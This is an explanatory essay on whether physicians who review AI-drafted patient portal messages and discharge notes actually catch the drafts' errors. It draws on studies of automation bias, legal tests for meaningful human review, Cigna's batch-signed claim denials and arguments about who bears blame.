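PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* tested 20 physicians on four AI-drafted replies that contained errors. On average the physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of these drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. At least 13 of the 20 (65%) missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent the drafts without any edits. At least a fifth of the physicians must therefore have edited a draft and left the error in. A notice that they had "reviewed and edited" the message would have been true despite the remaining error.

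The last two errors are the most worrying because the drafts read well and the mistakes were omissions. Only five physicians flagged the reply about the child. The potassium message also reads well but leaves out lisinopril.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use. Their trust had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no serious error. Biro and colleagues suspect that the good drafts contributed to the missed errors, because people pay less attention to a machine that is usually right.

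The study included only twenty physicians, all from one hospital system. The artificial setting may have made them more careful than usual because researchers were watching, or less careful because no patient could come to harm. "About a third" is therefore a rough estimate of the share of errors that physicians catch.

### How many mistakes reach patients

The risk that remains after a review depends on two numbers:

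> errors reaching patients = draft error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose 20% of a clinic's drafts contain a mistake (an invented figure) and its doctors catch a third of them (a figure from Biro and colleagues). Roughly 133 of every 1,000 messages would still contain a mistake (0.20 × 2/3 ≈ 0.133). Clinics with very different error rates could all use the same notice, "reviewed by Dr T".

| Clinic | Drafts with a mistake | Share caught | Mistakes reaching patients, per 1,000 messages |
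|---|---|---|---|
| Good drafts, careful review | 2% | 90% | 2 |
| Good drafts, typical review | 2% | One-third | 13 |
| Good drafts, nominal review | 2% | None | 20 |
| Weak drafts, careful review | 20% | 90% | 20 |
| Weak drafts, typical review | 20% | One-third | 133 |

A patient of the last clinic is more than 60 times as likely to get a mistaken message as a patient of the first. The third and fourth clinics are equally safe, though only one of them has honest reviewers.

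The two numbers are probably not independent. If a clinic replaces weak software with good software, its doctors may check the drafts less carefully. From the fourth row to the second, the drafts contain a tenth as many mistakes, but the mistakes reaching patients fall only from 20 to 13.

The formula also counts a misspelled drug name and a missed blood clot as one mistake each, and it leaves out any mistakes that doctors add. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, sometimes editing AI drafts directly and sometimes telling the AI what to change. Giving instructions took less effort but introduced errors. A doctor who approves a corrected draft without rereading it could therefore send a mistake that the first draft didn't contain.

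### What clinicians do with drafts in practice

In real clinics, clinicians never send most AI drafts to patients. NYU Stern describes a study of more than 55,000 messages at NYU Langone Health between October 2023 and August 2024, in which clinicians started from the AI's draft 19.4% of the time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists similar figures from other live pilots, including 12% and 20%. In one of these pilots, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

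Ignoring a bad draft is a form of review, and clinicians seem to be fairly good at it. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, examined 1,570 drafts at Stanford, of which clinicians had used 132. An AI judge counted 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one. The formula should therefore use the error rate of the drafts that clinicians choose, which is lower than the rate for all drafts. However, in a check of 100 messages, the judge's list of errors exactly matched a physician's only half the time.

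Some evidence also suggests that physicians at UC San Diego Health, where the notice reads "reviewed and edited", did review the AI drafts. In a study of 10,679 replies there, which Hu and colleagues summarize, physicians with access to AI drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. They tended to keep the AI's pleasantries and change the substance.

These studies mostly date from 2023 and 2024, when the drafts were often unhelpful and clinicians had good reason to read them skeptically. Better drafts need fewer changes, so clinicians will probably use more of them and edit less. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) warns that clinicians who edit too little may send poor parts of a draft to patients.

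A newer trial with real patients shows which mistakes get through. It is described by Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*. Researchers randomly assigned children leaving a pediatric emergency department to get either a conventional discharge document or one that an AI had drafted and a doctor had checked. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts. The formula gives a different result for each kind of mistake:

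| Mistake in the AI drafts | Number | Caught | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements with no support in the record | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviations expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |
| Both | 44 | 24 (55%) | 20 |

The doctors apparently noticed claims they didn't recognize, but missed it when the AI expanded an abbreviation into a plausible but wrong phrase. A clinic that knew only the overall 55% would not see that its reviewers missed nearly all mistakes of this kind. It could fix that easily, for example by having software look up abbreviations in a fixed list.

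The reviewers judged none of the remaining discrepancies to be serious, and families understood the two kinds of document equally well. The review missed some discrepancies, but there is no sign that they hurt anyone in this fairly small trial.

### Whether the doctor improves the AI's work

Studies often compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't, which is the comparison clinics need when deciding whether to buy the software. But a notice of review implies that the AI's output is better after a doctor has checked it, and the evidence for this is weaker.

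In recent results, physicians were more accurate with AI than without it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. The gain was smaller in a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, where access to a model raised the median score only from 74% to 76%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it, so the physicians who had access to it missed most of its advantage.

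In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by customizing GPT-4 to compare its assessment with the physician's and point out disagreements. They had 70 physicians use it to diagnose written cases.

| Who diagnosed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
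| AI alone | 87% (90% in the paper's summary) |

Physicians did much better with the AI than without it, but not measurably better than the AI alone. The differences between the last three rows were not statistically significant, and the score for AI alone comes from only 30 of its answers, so these results do not show that the physicians made it worse. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that reviews and meta-analyses published in 2026 also found mixed results for teams of doctors and AI.

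Human editing can slightly lower the quality of AI drafts. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues had six emergency physicians in Seoul edit AI drafts of discharge notes for 50 cases. Three other physicians then rated the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

| Quality | Written by physicians | AI draft | AI draft edited by physicians |
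|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The physicians made the drafts shorter and a little less correct, so on average their review added nothing to the notes' usefulness. But one draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians removed this error, and the least experienced one missed it. One such correction in 50 notes barely changes an average rating, although it may be the main reason to have a reviewer.

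However, in a 2023-era comparison of answers to eye patients, included in Hu and colleagues' review, experts working with AI gave better answers overall than experts alone or any model tested.

All of these experiments probably underestimate what a doctor can add, because the doctor and the AI worked from the same written material. In the potassium example, Dr T can see the medication list, which the drafting tool never received, and may remember that the patient tends to skip tablets. But most of these studies used models far weaker than those of late 2026. A better model leaves the doctor fewer mistakes to find and more good text that an edit could make worse. If a clinic gave such a model the whole chart, the doctor's advantage on routine messages might be small.

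### Convincing mistakes

Physicians are less likely to catch an AI's mistakes when its advice looks trustworthy. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians who had the right answer on their own resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. They resisted 92% of the wrong advice that came without a supporting citation, but only 35% of the wrong advice that came with one. Citations also made physicians who had been wrong more likely to accept good advice, raising acceptance from 34% to 77%, so removing citations wouldn't obviously help. The wrong answers with good citations may also have been harder to recognize as wrong, which would explain part of the drop in resistance.

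*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists followed the wrong suggestions about half the time, and the share of mammograms they graded correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong. Among the least experienced, it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

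Explaining the AI's reasoning does not reliably help reviewers catch its errors. Bonta supported AB 1979 by citing a study of a biased model, and *AI Consilium* notes that visual explanations in that study did not stop the model from misleading clinicians.

Having the doctor judge first should help more, and patients like it. However, Everett and colleagues found that physicians who gave their own opinion first scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw the AI's opinion first. A flaw in the procedure may explain this. Physicians who gave their opinion first pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case, and the transcripts suggested that the AI's supposedly independent analysis then leaned towards those answers. A clinic could avoid this by keeping the doctor's answer from the AI until the AI had given its own.

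### What the law counts as a real review

California's exemption for reviewed messages does not define review. Laws on automated decisions go further, because they have to specify how much human involvement makes a decision a human one.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has exceptions for contracts, decisions that a law authorizes and explicit consent, with tighter limits on health data. Under the data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, an organization can't avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve". Human oversight has to be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

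The United Kingdom has put a similar test in statute. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The act relaxes the general restriction on automated decisions but keeps stricter conditions for those that use health data.

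Colorado's new rules are the most specific about evidence. The state's attorney general adopted them on November 19, 2026, for a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, explains how they apply to hiring. If software ranks or scores a candidate and the employer looks at the result before or while deciding, the rules presume that the software materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person who decided:

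- independently reviewed substantial information other than the software's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to carry out that review;
- had the expertise to judge the subject.

Evidence that the employer has overruled the software also counts. A manager who reads work samples and interviews everyone can probably rebut the presumption, but one who just hires the top name on the list can't. Staney quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips as warning that saying "a human made the final call" does not by itself rebut the presumption.

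These rules are adopted but not yet final, and a court order has paused enforcement while the company xAI challenges the law. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, after giving the employer 60 days to fix the violation.

Health care and legal work fit these laws unevenly:

| Law | Health care | Legal services |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies to significant decisions, such as those on access to health services | Applies if software makes a significant decision about a person; ordinary advice leaves the decision to the client |
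| UK act | Applies to significant decisions, with stricter conditions for health data | As under the GDPR |
| Colorado's rules, as Staney describes them | The account concerns hiring | The account concerns hiring |

The European and British rules probably wouldn't cover the potassium message, because it explains a result and gives advice, or the memo to the bakery owner, because it leaves her to decide about her contract. They would be more likely to cover software that decided which patients could have an appointment or who qualified for legal aid.

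The tests are still a useful standard for Dr T's review. If Dr T clears forty drafts in ten minutes, each gets 15 seconds. Dr T has the expertise and, on paper, the authority, but not the time, and couldn't have reviewed much beyond the draft. Under Colorado's list, the clinic would have little evidence of a real review.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The clearest large-scale example of nominal review came from insurance, before hospitals had widely adopted generative AI. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that the American insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to flag claims in which the treatment was not on its list of accepted treatments for the diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that they could sign off 50 denials in ten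 seconds without opening a patient's file.

Cigna called the report misleading. It said the system was simple sorting technology that sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests and procedures. It also said the system didn't deny anyone treatment, because it was used after patients had received care. These points affect how much harm the system did, but they don't support the claim of medical review, because a doctor can't weigh a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds, even for an inexpensive test.

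A licensed doctor signed each denial, so the denials would have satisfied a rule that required only a licensed reviewer. The reporters needed internal records of how long each review took to show how much review the signatures represented.

### Who takes the blame

A doctor or lawyer who signs AI output accepts responsibility for it, but may not control how good it is or how much time they have to check it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the nearest human takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. This protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators were heavily blamed although the control panel had misled them about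 a valve that was stuck open.

Dr T would be in much the same position if the hospital bought a drafting tool that never received the medication list, scheduled forty drafts for review between two appointments, and labelled them all "reviewed by Dr T". As Nonalgorithmic notes, AB 2575's proposed limit on blaming clinicians for failing to override AI did not become law, so a software company in California can still try to blame them.

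In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they depend on people noticing when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence suggests people can't do well. Green argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt faulty software and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it.

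A clinic could produce that evidence by occasionally adding a draft with a known mistake to Dr T's queue, having the software stop the message before it reached the patient, and counting how many of the mistakes Dr T caught. If Dr T caught 8 of 20, the clinic would have a rough figure of 40% for the formula. This would be more informative than Colorado's evidence of disagreement, because a good reviewer of very accurate software would seldom disagree with it. Dr T might find the exercise insulting, but would probably read more carefully once it began.

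Experiments with mock jurors suggest that AI changes how people blame doctors, even when the doctor does the same thing. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked more than 1,300 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI. The share was about 73% when an AI had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, and 50% when the AI had missed it too. The cancer case showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

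The participants read a short summary, whereas real jurors hear experts and argue with one another. Still, a doctor who knows the results has a reason to go along with the AI, because a mistake looks more reckless if the doctor overruled the AI than if the doctor agreed with it. The study did not cover a radiologist who wrongly accepted a false alarm, but most doctors would expect a needless extra scan to lead to fewer lawsuits than a missed cancer. The threat of liability is supposed to make the signer check carefully, but it may therefore push the signer towards agreeing with the software.

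The usual reply to Elish and Green is that a named signer is at least someone to hold to account. Software can't lose a licence or answer a patient's questions, and if an unsigned message harms a patient, the hospital, the medical records company and the AI developer may each blame the other two. Naming Dr T doesn't release any of them from liability, since a court can hold several parties responsible for one injury. If the clinic can't send the message without Dr T's approval, Dr T also has the power to refuse to approve forty drafts in ten minutes.

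This reply is convincing when Dr T can refuse without serious consequences. A senior partner in a practice probably can, but a newly hired doctor whose employer counts messages per hour may not be able to, and California has just declined to protect clinicians who override the software. Elish objects to blaming people for things they could not control, which doesn't describe a doctor who missed the lisinopril despite having the chart, enough time and the freedom to use their own judgment. If the doctor had only 15 seconds, the objection applies, and the person who set the schedule should also answer for the message.
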